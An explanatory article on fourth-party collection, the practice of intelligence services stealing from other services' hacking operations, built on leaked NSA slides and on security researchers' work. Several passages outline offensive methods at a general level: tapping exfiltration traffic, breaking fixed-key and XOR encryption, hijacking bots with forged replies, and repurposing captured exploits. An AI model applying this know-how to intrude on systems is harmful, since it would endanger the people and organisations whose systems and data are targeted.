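# Fourth-party collection: how intelligence services steal from other intelligence services

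## What fourth-party collection is

Fourth-party collection is the intelligence trade's name for one service stealing data that another has collected. In one case, South Korean state hackers placed implants, malicious programs that keep access to a machine and send its data out, on North Korean officials' computers. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic eavesdropping, got onto the machines that received the data and copied it. An NSA employee described this as fourth-party collection in *Is there "fifth party" collection?*, an undated thread from the agency's internal forum.

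In fourth-party collection, an intelligence service takes data, tools or access from a foreign service's hacking operation. In the Korean case, the North Korean officials are the original owners, South Korea is the first thief, and the NSA is the collector. Breaking into computers to gather intelligence is called computer network exploitation (CNE). The collector benefits because the first thief has already picked the targets, broken in and arranged a way to get the material home. The first thief now has to defend the stolen material on its own machines, where it can be stolen again.

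### Counting the parties

Guerrero-Saade and Raiu (2017), in *Walking in your enemy's shadow*, give the fullest public account of the practice. Both then worked as researchers at the security company Kaspersky Lab, and they sort intelligence by how a service comes to have it:

- **First-party collection** is what a service gathers for itself, by interception or by hacking.
- **Second-party collection** is what partner agencies share with it. The partner may have got the material from someone else.
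- **Third-party collection** is what it gets through organisations that hold or carry other people's data, such as internet providers, social media platforms and advertising networks, whether or not they know.
- **Fourth-party collection** is what it takes from a foreign service's CNE.
- **Fifth-party collection** is what reaches it when the service it is robbing is, in turn, robbing another service.

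They concede that insiders may quarrel with these definitions, and the NSA does use the third category differently, because its "parties" are states. An agency slide from about 2012, *Approved SIGINT Partners* (SIGINT is signals intelligence, the interception of communications), lists four second parties: Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which form the Five Eyes alliance with the United States. It also lists 33 third parties, from Algeria to the United Arab Emirates. The NSA draws up agreements with these states for particular missions and shares only specified kinds of information with them, as its signals intelligence deputy director, Meals (2003), explained in *Chef's Choice*.

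A fourth party can be one of the NSA's third-party partners, even though the numbering implies a state with no agreement at all. "Korea" is on the list of third parties, so the service in the opening example very probably belonged to a partner state when the NSA stole from it. A 2008 article in SIDtoday, a newsletter for NSA staff, is titled *'4th Party Collection' Taking Advantage of Non-Partner Computer Network Exploitation Activity*, but its text describes hacking from outside the Five Eyes. "Non-partner" therefore has to mean a service outside the Five Eyes. The looser partners knew, or should have known, that they could be targets. Der Spiegel's *How the NSA Targets Germany and Europe* quotes an internal presentation: "We can, and often do, target the signals of most 3rd party foreign partners."

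NSA staff also used the rest of the definition loosely. The 2008 article allows for a first thief who is "opportunistic" and has no state behind him. SIDtoday's *Who Else Is Targeting Your Target?* (2010) defines "fourth party exfil" more narrowly in a footnote, as data copied on its way from the victim's computer to the attacker's. (Exfiltration means moving stolen data out of a victim's network.) The forum thread uses the wider sense, which includes data obtained "passively or actively", and the employee who answered in it applied the same label to a captured hacking tool.

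The thread began with the question of whether fifth-party collection had ever happened. The employee thought it probably had, because the NSA was using South Korea's operation to see into North Korea's hacking programme, where some of South Korea's targets worked. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu call this the "unicorn" of the field and attribute it mostly to luck.

### Older than hacking

A commenter from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, pointed out in the same thread that "4th party" was a term of interception and codebreaking long before CNE existed. The commenter recalled a case from the 1970s in which a GCHQ station collected the enciphered traffic of one country's internal security service, and codebreakers read it. The messages contained that country's own intercepts of a neighbour's internal security traffic, which made the collection fourth-party. Some of the neighbour's messages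 contained what it had learned by listening to people in its own country, which the commenter guessed was "5th party". The account is one anonymous person's memory, decades later, and names neither country. Collection of this kind doesn't require computers, because it can happen whenever a service sends what it has stolen over a channel that someone else can read.

*The Espionage That Won — and Almost Lost — the War at El Alamein* (New Lines Magazine, 2022) reconstructs a better documented case from the Second World War. In autumn 1941 an Italian counterintelligence unit opened the safe of the US military attaché in Rome, photographed a codebook and put it back. Italy, and soon Germany, could then read the cables of Colonel Bonner Fellers, the US attaché in Cairo, who reported to Washington in detail on the British army. British codebreakers were meanwhile reading German messages in the Enigma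 cipher, and from late April 1942 these cited a "particularly reliable source" on British plans. On 10 June they deciphered a message in which the source judged British training "inferior according to American ideas", which suggested that the leak came from an American or an American code. Britain warned the United States, which confirmed the breach within a week. After a further week's delay over a mislaid radiogram, the Americans changed the code and the leak ended.

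Britain had little use for the stolen reports, many of which described its own forces, but it learned that somebody was stealing them. Even so, the leak ran for about two months after the first decrypt that pointed to it. A collector may also see what another service has stolen without knowing how. The British worked out how the Axis had obtained the code only in 1944, when they questioned members of the Italian unit in Rome.

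By January 2008 the term was being applied to hacking. The SIDtoday article of that month came from Menwith Hill Station, an NSA base in northern England, where a team was looking for ways to exploit keyloggers, programs that record what a person types. Its first subject was the Kurdistan Democratic Party, a party in northern Iraq. Someone had installed a commercial keylogger called Perfect Keylogger on computers that seemed to belong to internet cafés in Iran and Iraq, and on at least one machine at the Iraqi foreign ministry. The program sent its reports to ordinary email accounts, which the team traced to terminals it believed belonged to the party. The method was simple, but the reports contained passwords and documents that conventional interception might never have caught.

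### Where a hacking operation lies open

A larger operation has more parts, and an outsider can spy on it from any of them. The implant on the victim's machine collects files and sends them to a command-and-control server, which the hackers use to instruct their implants and receive what they send back. Careful hackers put relays in between. In Guerrero-Saade and Raiu's example, the implant sends data only to server P, which sends it only to server Q, which passes it on to server R, so an investigator who seizes one machine learns little about the rest. Some relays belong to strangers. Schneier's *NSA/GCHQ/CSEC Infecting Innocent Computers Worldwide* describes a Five Eyes effort to infect uninvolved computers for use as launching pads. A staging server holds tools, or stolen files waiting to be moved on. The last machine in the chain is the operator's own.

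| Part of the operation | What it does for the first thief | How an outsider can look in |
|---|---|---|
| Implant on the victim's machine | Gathers data and carries out instructions | Break into the same machine, or give orders to an implant that does not check who is giving them |
| Route from victim to server | Carries the stolen data | Tap a cable, a router or an internet provider along the way |
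| Relays | Hide where the data is going | Tap the traffic between any two of them |
| Command-and-control server | Receives data, sends instructions | Break in, or gain access through the company that hosts it |
| Staging server | Stores tools and stolen files | Break in and copy what is there |
| Operator's machine | Lets the hackers read the take and direct the work | Record the operator's logins on the server, or hide tracking code in stolen files that the operator will open |

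Sending stolen data through relays makes it harder for police to trace, but each extra relay also adds a stretch of cable where another service with wide access to the internet's backbone could intercept the data. Encryption helps the service that first stole the data, though perhaps less than one would expect, because the keys have to be stored on an automated system. If that system is reachable from the internet, the other service can break into it instead of having to break the encryption.

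Guerrero-Saade and Raiu see the servers as the weak point. They argue that skill at breaking into other people's machines does not carry over to looking after one's own, and that hackers often watch their command-and-control servers no more closely than people watch ordinary computers. Governments also tend to ask more of a successful hacking team without giving it more staff or time, which leads to lapsed registrations, bad configurations and reused passwords.

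They also doubt that even the strongest agency would build new tools for a single server unless it were exceptionally valuable. The agency would first check whether an exploit it already has (code that uses a software flaw to gain access) would work, whether it already holds a password, and whether a company or an ally could let it in. If those options looked poor, it might drop the target. This is outsiders' reasoning about how large bureaucracies behave, and no leaked rulebook supports it. But it fits the employee's account of how the Korean operation began, in which the NSA had almost no access to North Korea and South Korea's hacking programme was easier to get into.

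### What there is to take

The most obvious gain is the stolen data, and the first thief loses nothing it would notice when that data is copied. The collector can also learn about the theft itself. In the 2008 article, the Menwith Hill team wants to know who installed the keyloggers as well as what they recorded. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu add a subtler gain, which they call tasking-by-proxy. A service that knows a region well has already worked out which officials and computers matter there. By watching which targets that service keeps returning to, a collector can learn which ones matter without the easily detected work of mapping a foreign organisation from scratch.

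Another service's tools are also worth taking. A staging server may hold exploits, implants, and even source code. The most valuable item is a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that has no patch yet. It can become worthless the day the software maker fixes the flaw, so a collector has reason to use it at once. Using another service's tool for one's own ends is called repurposing. It is harder to hide than copying files, because the tool has to run on somebody's machine, where the victim or a security company may find it.

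A collector can also take over the first thief's access to its victims, which is called victim stealing. For example, if the first thief's implant accepts new programs without checking where they come from, a collector who understands the implant can send its own program and take control of the machine. The collector may then remove the first thief's software, or leave it in place and share the victim so that a capable rival doesn't wonder why it lost access. Sharing is risky because if one careless group attracts investigators, they may find everyone else on the machine too. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu recall a computer in the Middle East, nicknamed the "Magnet of Threats", that carried implants from six hacking groups. Its investigation led to the discovery of the Equation Group.

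All of these appear in the NSA's *Fourth Party Opportunities*, a slide deck that divides the practice into four methods.

### Why the evidence is thin

A service that copies data from a cable leaves no trace on the victim's machine or the thief's server. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu say that researchers in their position cannot observe this kind of collection. Breaking into a server can leave traces, but someone needs access to the server to find them, and most security companies do not allow their staff to break into one.

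Takeovers also complicate attribution, the work of establishing who is responsible for an operation. The security company Thinkst noted in *If the NSA has been hacking everything, how has nobody seen them* (2015) that an attack with one country's malware and habits may be the work of an NSA team that has taken over the operation. Some fourth-party collection may therefore already be on the public record but attributed to the first thief, though nobody can say how much. Neither side has much reason to disclose it, since the collector would lose its access and the first thief would have to admit both that it was spying and that another service stole from it.

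Public knowledge of fourth-party collection comes from four kinds of source. Leaked documents are the frankest because their writers were addressing colleagues, not trying to persuade the public. The most important are the NSA files that the contractor Edward Snowden took and that Der Spiegel and other outlets published. Their reliability varies, though. A team may use a slide deck to promote what it hopes to do, and the Korean story is one employee's recollection in a forum post, with no dates and no count of what the NSA obtained. The files also stop around 2013 and show only one alliance from the inside. The NSA looks like the world's chief collector, perhaps partly because its files were the ones that leaked.

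Anonymous officials can tell journalists about operations that left no trace for anyone else to find, but readers cannot check these accounts, and an official who talks about a secret success usually has some purpose in doing so. Forensic reports from security companies are easier to check, because other researchers can often examine the same malware and disagree. However, these reports tend to establish that a second party was on a server without establishing who it was. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu write of their own finds that they "cannot be certain of the intent or provenance" of what they recovered. In government advisories, agencies put their names to an accusation and often publish technical details that network owners can test. They seldom reveal how they identified the operators, which they sometimes did by being on the server themselves.

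## The four methods in the NSA's own slides

*Fourth Party Opportunities* is the leaked document that sets out fourth-party collection as a whole. The NSA's hacking division, Tailored Access Operations (TAO), made its 26 slides some time after May 2011. The subtitle, *I drink your milkshake*, comes from the film *There Will Be Blood*, in which an oil man boasts that he has drained a neighbour's oil through wells on the surrounding land. The slides define the practice as using "CCNE accesses" to get intelligence from the victims of foreign hacking. CCNE presumably stands for counter-CNE, hacking directed at other hackers.

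A TAO team called the Fourth Party IPT made the deck. *NSA Summaries*, a catalogue of the published Snowden files by the researcher Parsons, places the work in TAO's Cyber Counterintelligence Division, so the team was probably part of that division. The division's name fits fourth-party collection, because a counterintelligence unit gets into foreign hacking operations to protect its own side and can then also read what the hackers are stealing from everyone else.

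According to Parsons, the fourth parties in the slides include rival intelligence agencies outside the Five Eyes, criminals, and even spouses who spy on one another. This broad definition makes sense for the NSA, because an official's emails are equally useful to it whether a foreign service or a spouse is copying them. But it also means that even a long list of fourth-party successes, if published, might include few foreign services.

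Der Spiegel published the deck on 17 January 2015, along with hundreds of pages of other files. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), a digital-rights group, quotes the magazine's claim that the practice was "so successful that the NSA even has a name for it". Having a name for the practice is weak evidence that it succeeded. The slides are good evidence that the NSA had a team for the work and had thought through how to do it, but much weaker evidence of how much it obtained.

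### Passive acquisition

In passive acquisition, the NSA copies stolen data as it crosses a network that the NSA already taps. The agency needs a tap in the right place, a pattern that identifies the traffic as stolen data, and a way to decode it. This method leaves no trace on the hackers' machines or the victim's, but the NSA gets only what the hackers send past the tap after collection starts.

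An early operation of this kind could require very little decoding. In a case that SIDtoday described in January 2008, a keylogger could record typing, chats and pictures of the screen, and it sent them all by ordinary email. Some reports went to Gmail accounts, which the team took as a sign that the recipient wanted to read them from different places. Others went to addresses at five or more private internet domains, all registered in Erbil, in the Kurdish north of Iraq. Hardware addresses helped the team link the recipients to the Kurdistan Democratic Party.

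The people whose typing was captured in these reports seemed to be influential, and the team thought somebody had chosen them for their links to the Kurdistan Regional Government. The party helped to run that government, so this may have been closer to domestic surveillance than to foreign espionage. The team had also identified a network that it associated with the Kurdistan Security Service, which leaves some doubt about whether a party or a state body first stole the data. Menwith Hill passed its findings to NSA analysts in Georgia who covered Kurdish affairs and to the NSA's Threat Operations Center, which works on network defence. The article mentions no intelligence report based on these findings. It shows that the NSA could read the stolen material and thought it promising when the team described its work as initial development.

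Guerrero-Saade and Raiu expect this kind of exposure from hackers with small budgets. These groups often rely on cloud providers, open proxies and other public services, both to save money and to hide among their many other users. A large agency may already have access to those services through the companies that run them. The companies also have less reason than usual to object, because the hackers are abusing their brand.

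### Why encryption helps less than it seems

More careful hackers encrypt what they steal. The best evidence of how the NSA dealt with this is its *TRANSGRESSION Overview for Pod58* (2010), slides by a team that did codebreaking against foreign hacking operations. In February 2010 the team had a separate person assigned to lead work on each of several sets of hackers, including VOYEUR, the agency's name for an Iranian operation. The entry for VOYEUR lists two kinds of work, "Victim Exfil" (the data the Iranians were taking from their victims) and "SSL Collection". SSL is the encryption that protected ordinary web traffic, so the hackers seem to have used a standard and fairly strong method. The NSA was collecting the traffic anyway, but the entry doesn't show how much of it the team could read.

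Other hackers devised their own encryption methods, many of which could be broken without difficult mathematics. Some malware used a fixed key. The implant has to carry this key to encrypt data, so anyone who captures one copy and takes it apart can read the traffic of every other copy with the same key. Other hackers derived the key from information in the header of each message or packet. This changes the key more often, but an analyst who has learned the rule from one implant can work out each new key from the header.

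The NSA slides also list "masking", the simplest form of which combines every byte of a file with the same secret byte. The operation is called exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), and applying it a second time with the same byte restores the original. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a computer can try them all in an instant. A group that the NSA called WIDOWKEY used this as one layer, a fixed mask as another, and the cipher Triple DES as a third. If the first two layers come one after the other, the second adds very little. For a piece of the original data *p* and masks *a* and *b*,

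(*p* ⊕ *a*) ⊕ *b* = *p* ⊕ (*a* ⊕ *b*),

which is the same as using a single mask. Triple DES is a serious cipher whose key nobody could find by trying every possibility, but the implant still needs a key it can use. Even so, understanding a scheme was not the same as reading the traffic. The slides list WIDOWKEY's data under "future processing and decryption", although the team could already describe the layers.

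The service that first steals the data can avoid some of these problems by using public-key encryption. Its implant then carries only a public key, which can encrypt data but not decrypt it, and the private key stays with the operators. A fourth-party collector can no longer get the decryption key by taking the implant apart. It has to find the machine that holds the private key, which takes more than passive interception.

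The NSA had good reason to return to listening where it could. An existing tap can be pointed at one more kind of traffic with little extra work, and a key stolen in a single break-in can make traffic collected passively over a long period readable. The list of TRANSGRESSION's work reflects this. For four sets of hackers, the team's task was to decode or decrypt "passive collect", and only one of those four entries also includes data that TAO had obtained by hacking. The team ran more than 50 automated workflows a day in XKEYSCORE, the NSA's system for searching intercepted traffic. The team and its partners could sometimes handle difficult formats. In one case, hackers split stolen emails into pieces and scattered them across the channels of a satellite signal, and the Five Eyes agencies put them back together. SIDtoday told analysts to look for the label "4PXFIL" beside an email, which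 meant that they could read it because someone else had hacked their target.

### Active acquisition

Active acquisition means breaking into the first thief's infrastructure, such as a server where stolen files accumulate. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu describe how a disciplined collector would probably do this. A stolen password might work for a short time, but the owner can change it. The collector could instead alter a program the owner already trusts, such as the one that handles remote logins, so that it also lets the collector in. If the server is valuable enough, the collector installs its own implant, which copies the victims' files as they arrive and monitors the operators when they connect.

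Active access lets the collector do things that a tap often can't, such as read files stored before it got in, take tools that the first thief has stored, and perhaps find the keys to traffic it has been recording but can't read. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu note that the collector can also replace or disrupt the first thief's campaign, though it has good reason to leave the campaign alone if it wants the data to keep coming.

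The NSA's operations against South Korean hackers and against BYZANTINE CANDOR, a Chinese group, were of this kind. TAO seems to have treated such work as routine. Among the servers it used to deliver exploits to targets' computers, it assigned one to CCNE against China, one to CCNE against Russia and one to everybody else. The NSA's TRANSGRESSION slides show the path that data could take. It starts with the victim and a listening post, presumably the server where the foreign hackers received stolen files. A TAO operation comes next, followed by several processing systems, including TRANSGRESSION's own decoding. The data ends up in PINWALE, a database of intercepted content that analysts could search.

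Discovery is more likely than with a tap because the collector has to leave something on a machine that a professional hacker owns or controls. An operator might notice an unfamiliar program or a login at an odd hour, or a hosting company or security researcher might find the intrusion first. If the first thief finds out, it can move to new servers, and it might keep the old one running with misleading documents on it. The collector can't easily tell whether a server is neglected or being used as bait.

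### Victim stealing and sharing

In the third method, the collector uses a weakness in the first thief's implant to take over the infected computers or share access to them. The fullest published account of the NSA doing something like this involves a criminal botnet. A botnet is a collection of infected computers, called bots, that one person or group controls together. DEFIANTWARRIOR, a 65-slide deck from May 2010 that Parsons summarises, describes the FBI taking over a botnet. The FBI quarantined the bots in the United States, directed those belonging to the US military to the NSA's Threat Operations Center, and sent the foreign ones to a TAO server. TAO could then use the foreign bots to break into other computers, study networks, or launch attacks that nobody could trace to the United States.

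TAO could also take over bots directly, using a method called QUANTUMBOT. When an infected machine asks its controller for instructions, an NSA tap detects the request, and the NSA sends a forged reply that directs the machine to a server TAO controls. The NSA doesn't have to block the real reply, but the forged one has to arrive first. NSA slides published in 2015 give similar conditions for this family of attacks. The target's software has to be vulnerable, its request has to cross a satellite link or fibre cable that the NSA can monitor, and the forged reply has to arrive before the real one. After that, the NSA can install a more durable implant without the same time pressure.

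The first thief may notice that one of its machines has stopped reporting, and the victim may find the additional foreign software. The DEFIANTWARRIOR slides warned operators to use the bots for work that was useful enough to justify the effort, without getting caught easily or revealing that a state was involved. TAO packed each copy of its software differently and gave it its own key, so that a researcher who found one copy could not automatically recognise or read the others. The owners of the fixed-key malware in the TRANSGRESSION slides had not taken this precaution.

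The botnet work doesn't show that the NSA often stole victims from other intelligence services. Bots come and go as people clean or replace their computers, and a criminal with thousands of them may not miss a few. A service with an implant in one foreign ministry is likely to notice if it stops responding, so a collector there has more reason to share the victim.

### Repurposing

Repurposing requires a copy of somebody else's exploit or implant and people who can work out how it functions. It saves the collector the time and money of writing its own. Repurposing was part of the original charter of the NSA's TRANSGRESSION team, which was to "discover, understand, evaluate, and exploit" foreign hacking tools and the systems behind them.

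One method can also supply tools for another. In the NSA's forum thread, an employee mentioned a zero-day exploit that the agency had apparently captured through passive collection and then used itself. Any service that sends an exploit across a network it doesn't control, including the NSA, risks having it captured the same way, and Chinese hackers were using NSA exploits before anyone leaked them to the public.

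The risk that a repurposed tool will expose the collector depends on who finds it. An outside investigator who recognises the tool will probably blame the service that wrote it, which suits the collector. But if antivirus companies already have a signature for the tool, their software can detect it when the collector uses it too. The service that wrote the tool is best placed to notice its own exploit in an attack it didn't carry out, and may then wonder how someone got a copy.

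### Finding the hackers in the first place

A collector can't use any of these methods against a hacking operation it doesn't know about. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu regard the starting point as what they call cyber situational awareness, which means knowing who is active, how they work, what they have been told to collect and how well they protect themselves. The NSA built part of this picture from traffic it was already intercepting.

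One source was the crash reports that Windows offered to send Microsoft when a program failed. *NSA Collects MS Windows Error Information* (Schneier, 2017) reproduces Der Spiegel's account of how TAO used them. Staff entered a target computer's internet address or another identifier into a database, and the system alerted them whenever that computer crashed and prompted its user to report the problem. An internal presentation called this a "neat way" to gain "passive access". The reports probably came from XKEYSCORE.

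Such a report could help to reveal a rival, since a badly written implant can crash the program it is hiding in. In Der Spiegel's account, though, TAO had already picked the computer, so crash reports are better suited to discovering who else is on a known target than to finding an unknown hacking group. Parsons lists another deck from the same release, *SPINALTAP: Making Passive Sexy for Generation Cyber*, whose title suggests that interception was perhaps seen as unglamorous.

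Another lead came from odd traffic at the edge of American networks. In a case called BOXINGRUMBLE, outside computers sent the US military's unclassified network requests to look up internet names. The requests went to machines that didn't provide that service, and the names didn't belong to the network. The NSA slides call this behaviour suspicious but not dangerous. TAO forged answers that sent the computers to its own covert servers, where it could look at them more closely, instead of blocking the requests as a purely defensive team might have done.

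HIDDENSALAMANDER was meant to detect all the botnet activity that passed the NSA's sensors. It was part of TURMOIL, the agency's system for sorting intercepted traffic as it arrived. Parsons dates the 21 slides about it to 2010 or later. Analysts wrote signatures for known malware, and HIDDENSALAMANDER compared traffic against them and recorded what matched. It was supposed to raise an alarm only if the activity was urgent and relevant, for example because it involved an important target or a network the NSA protected. The records would let analysts follow a botnet without already being experts on it. A planned display called POUNDSAND would show where each infected machine was, which family of malware it carried, and whether it was an ordinary bot or one that sent commands to others. Its designers hoped it might also show which attack commands the NSA could exploit.

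According to the slides, botnets whose machines passed orders among themselves, with no central server, were among the hardest to follow, and encrypted botnets defeated most attempts at tracking and reporting. This seems slightly at odds with the TRANSGRESSION team's long list of weak ciphers, but the two teams had different problems. Codebreakers who already know about a group can capture its malware and study it for months. A sensor on a cable has to recognise the group's traffic as it passes, so even encryption that codebreakers could break may keep the traffic from being noticed.

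## NSA operations against South Korean, Chinese and unidentified hackers

### South Korea

An employee who had worked on the project wrote in the NSA forum thread that the agency's own access to North Korea was "next to nothing" when it broke into South Korea's hacking programme. South Korea was putting a lot of resources into targeting the North. The NSA had little interest in the South itself, though its interest grew somewhat when South Korean hackers "started targeting us a bit more".

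The team found South Korean implants on the computers of a few North Korean officials. Through these implants, the NSA could collect data only from the officials South Korea had chosen to target.

Parsons summarises two other documents that, like the NSA's list of third parties, indicate that South Korea was a partner. An undated chart puts it in "Tier B", the states with which the NSA had "focused cooperation", and an April 2013 paper lists it among the ten members of SIGINT Seniors Pacific, a group of eavesdropping agencies. The NSA could presumably have asked South Korea for the North Korean material, and perhaps it did, but a partner hands over only what it wants to share. The employee didn't explain why the NSA took the files instead.

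The best-known example of fifth-party collection is the employee's account of the North Korean hackers among South Korea's targets. Strictly defined, fifth-party collection would require the NSA to receive something that North Korea had stolen from somebody else. An implant on a North Korean hacker's computer could easily pick up such files, but the employee didn't mention any and wrote only "I guess that would be the fifth party collect".

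The discovery of the North Korean hackers led the NSA to step up its own operations against the North because, the employee wrote, nobody wants to "rely on an untrusted actor". The employee didn't spell out the risks, but they probably included South Korea losing its access through a mistake the NSA couldn't prevent, or dropping a target the NSA still cared about. Some of the work against South Korea also helped the NSA get into the North directly. The employee didn't say how, but it may have shown the NSA which officials' computers an outsider could reach.

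A collector also has to retrieve the copied files without revealing itself to the hackers who first stole them. Techdirt's *Snowden Documents Show NSA Can't Keep Its Eyes On Its Own Papers* quotes Der Spiegel's account of one NSA technique. The agency's hackers send the files towards the server of an uninvolved outsider, which they call a "Scapegoat Target", and the NSA's taps copy the files on the way, so anyone who traces the theft finds the outsider's server. Der Spiegel warned that such methods could escalate conflict between agencies. No published document shows the NSA using this technique in the Korean operation.

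In late 2014 hackers attacked the film studio Sony Pictures, and the FBI blamed North Korea, which led to new US sanctions. In January 2015 The New York Times reported that the NSA's access to North Korea had played a role in that attribution, according to *NSA Secretly Hijacked Existing Malware to Spy on N. Korea, Others*. The access had begun with the South Korean implants and later relied on the NSA's own malware. The forum thread can't be used to check the newspaper's report, because Snowden took his files in 2013, before the attack. If the newspaper was right, files copied from an ally's servers contributed indirectly to a public accusation against a state, though the access did not stop the attack.

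### A captured zero-day

The same employee described a second case more vaguely, probably because parts of it were too secret to share with foreign allies. The NSA was trying to spy on a target the employee didn't name when it noticed that somebody else was having "great success" against the same target with a zero-day exploit. The NSA found the exploit in traffic it was intercepting and repurposed it, which the employee called a "Big win".

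At least two services were now relying on the same flaw, so if a victim caught either of them and the software maker issued a patch, both would lose it. Until then, everyone else who used the software remained exposed, possibly including people the NSA was supposed to protect. The employee didn't mention whether anyone considered telling the maker. The account doesn't include a date, the product or the hackers' names, so nobody outside the agency can check it or trace what happened to the flaw.

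### BYZANTINE CANDOR

The NSA's work against Chinese hackers had a stronger defensive motive. The agency used the cover name BYZANTINE HADES for a large set of Chinese intrusions into American networks. According to Vice's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, it more or less replaced TITAN RAIN, an earlier name that had reached the press. An NSA slide described by The Washington Times (2015) listed more than 500 "significant intrusions" at the Pentagon and at least 1,600 penetrated computers. Slides summarised by Parsons put the cost of assessing the damage and rebuilding defences at over $100 million.

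BYZANTINE CANDOR was one part of this activity. The hackers sent victims deceptive emails carrying malware, seeking Defense Department secrets, economic and commodities information, and material on current events. They took more than 2,500 files from two defence contractors.

Parsons's summary of *BYZANTINE HADES: An Evolution of Collection*, a slide deck from June 2010, outlines how the NSA traced these thefts. Analysts told TAO what they knew about the group. TAO checked whether the computers they had identified were vulnerable, then collected and reviewed data. From this, TAO learned how the Chinese operators moved stolen files and how their methods differed from its own. Data from a source called ARROWECLIPSE then led TAO to a series of physical and virtual machines, which it also broke into. (A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one.) The NSA attributed one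 of the virtual machines to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and believed it belonged to the team's leader.

*NSA's TAO Division Codewords*, a glossary, lists ARROWECLIPSE as the name of TAO's operation to monitor BYZANTINE CANDOR. Parsons takes it for an unknown actor that had already compromised the Chinese group and whose data the NSA was collecting, which would make this another case of fifth-party collection. The glossary's explanation seems more likely, since there is no other sign of such an actor.

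The break-ins gave the NSA four kinds of material:

- **Future targets.** The hackers had gathered biographies of senior White House officials, and of employees of the government and of defence contractors with security clearances.
- **Victim data.** The NSA could see what the hackers had taken, and from whom.
- **Tools.** TAO obtained source code and new tools, and learned which exploits the group was using.
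- **The operators.** TAO learned enough about the probable team leader to write a profile of him or her under the cover name CUTEBOY.

Some of these details come from the political scientist Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. In *NSA Using Cyberattack for Defense*, Schneier quotes Buchanan's argument that the case shows a state breaking into another's networks for truly defensive reasons. Defenders can use a list of future targets to learn whom to protect before the first deceptive email arrives, and they can use source code to write signatures for tools not yet used against them.

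The NSA had an automated system for using such information on the networks it protected. The system could block an attack, slow it down, or let the attacker believe it had succeeded. By 2011 it was blocking 28 major categories of threat. In one case the defenders anticipated and stopped a BYZANTINE HADES attempt against four senior military leaders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Buchanan's account doesn't show that the warning came from the BYZANTINE CANDOR machines, so the case shows what such intelligence can do, but not necessarily what this operation achieved. The Chinese side would also have had no easy way to tell a defensive break-in from preparation for an attack, since files about the hackers' future targets are as useful to a spy as to a defender.

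The NSA also put collection first in a related episode. In 2009, according to the Der Spiegel account that Techdirt quotes, the NSA noticed a breach affecting Defense Department workers. It traced the breach to a command-and-control server in Asia, then to China, and tapped into the results of other Chinese attacks, including data stolen from the United Nations. Staff at Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters, kept reading while the hackers took more internal UN data. A 2011 NSA report described this as a success: "NSA is able to tap into Chinese SIGINT collection". Neither Techdirt nor TechCentral.ie's *NSA creates and hijacks malware* (2015), which also covers the episode, names the Chinese group, so it may not have been BYZANTINE CANDOR. There is no published record of a discussion about telling the UN.

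### INTOLERANT

In the third operation, the NSA and its partners didn't know which hackers they were stealing from. By March 2010, Menwith Hill and Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSE, had found a stream of stolen email that they named INTOLERANT. SIDtoday published their account that May. Nearly half of the traffic matched subjects the agencies were already looking for, and analysts soon wrote several reports from it.

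When the hackers infected a new victim, they first took the whole inbox, which could go back months or years, and then took only new mail. On an average day, the agencies saw hundreds of these emails crossing a satellite link in pieces. The hackers' programs disguised each piece and gave it a false source address and a different destination, which put the pieces on busy channels where they looked like background noise. Menwith Hill, CSE, GCHQ and NSA headquarters had to work together to decode them.

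The satellite also protected the hackers' identity. Its beam reached everyone in a wide area, so the hackers could presumably receive the pieces with a dish without being at any of the listed addresses. The team had hoped that the beam would cover few enough countries to reveal the culprit, but it covered too many. The skill involved and the choice of victims suggested a state, but the team did not name one. The number of Tibetans, Uighurs and Chinese dissidents among the victims may suggest China, but the Five Eyes were interested in many of the same people, so the list of victims isn't enough to identify the hackers.

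### Whom to warn

The INTOLERANT team wrote that "efforts are also being made to inform relevant parties", starting with the NSA's own Threat Operations Center. This was to protect American and British operations. If a British official emailed an Indian diplomat, for example, the hackers would have the message as soon as they copied the diplomat's inbox.

| Victims of INTOLERANT | Mentioned in the plan to inform people? |
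|---|---|
| Indian diplomats and the Indian navy | Diplomats yes, navy no |
| Central Asian diplomats | No |
| Chinese human rights defenders | No |
| Tibetan pro-democracy figures | No |
| Uighur activists | No |
| European special representative to Afghanistan, and Indian photojournalism | Representative yes, journalism no |
| Tibetan government in exile | No |

Even the two entries marked "yes" are uncertain. Parsons thinks the American and British authorities were interested in alerting the Indian and European officials themselves. But the "relevant parties" could also have been the Americans and Britons who dealt with those officials and who could then be more careful about what they wrote. In that case the agencies may not have planned to warn any of the victims. The Intercept (2015) reported that notification "was given", but the team described only efforts in progress. The NSA declined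 to comment on what it called the outlet's speculation, and GCHQ would not answer questions about the programmes. Parsons notes that the team didn't mention notifying the activists or journalists, or any wish by Canada to notify anyone.

The argument against warning the victims is that their reaction could alert the hackers. People who learn that someone is reading their email change their passwords, clean their computers and tell colleagues. The hackers would lose access to several inboxes at once and might conclude that somebody could read their satellite traffic. They could then change a method that four sites had worked hard to decode, and the agencies would lose the emails and their chance of finding out who was behind the operation. Victims would lose something too, if the agencies were going to use that knowledge to stop the hackers later. A vague warning might have protected the source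 better, but a victim who doesn't know what is wrong may not fix it.

But the victims are harmed while the agencies watch. A stolen inbox may weaken a diplomat's position in negotiations. A Uighur or Tibetan activist's inbox may contain the names of relatives and contacts whom a hostile government could arrest. The copying continues as long as nobody warns the victims, and the agencies benefit from it. The agencies may have intended to use what they learned to protect people, but the activists had no say in this decision and no way to know about it. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the intelligence was worth the harm.

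The plan put the agencies' own exposure first. Britain warned the United States about Colonel Fellers's cables in 1942, when the stolen reports described British forces. The NSA also treated American botnet victims differently from foreign ones. According to TechCentral.ie, it referred the Americans' computers to the FBI's Office of Victim Assistance. A way to warn victims therefore existed, at least for Americans whose computers criminals had infected.

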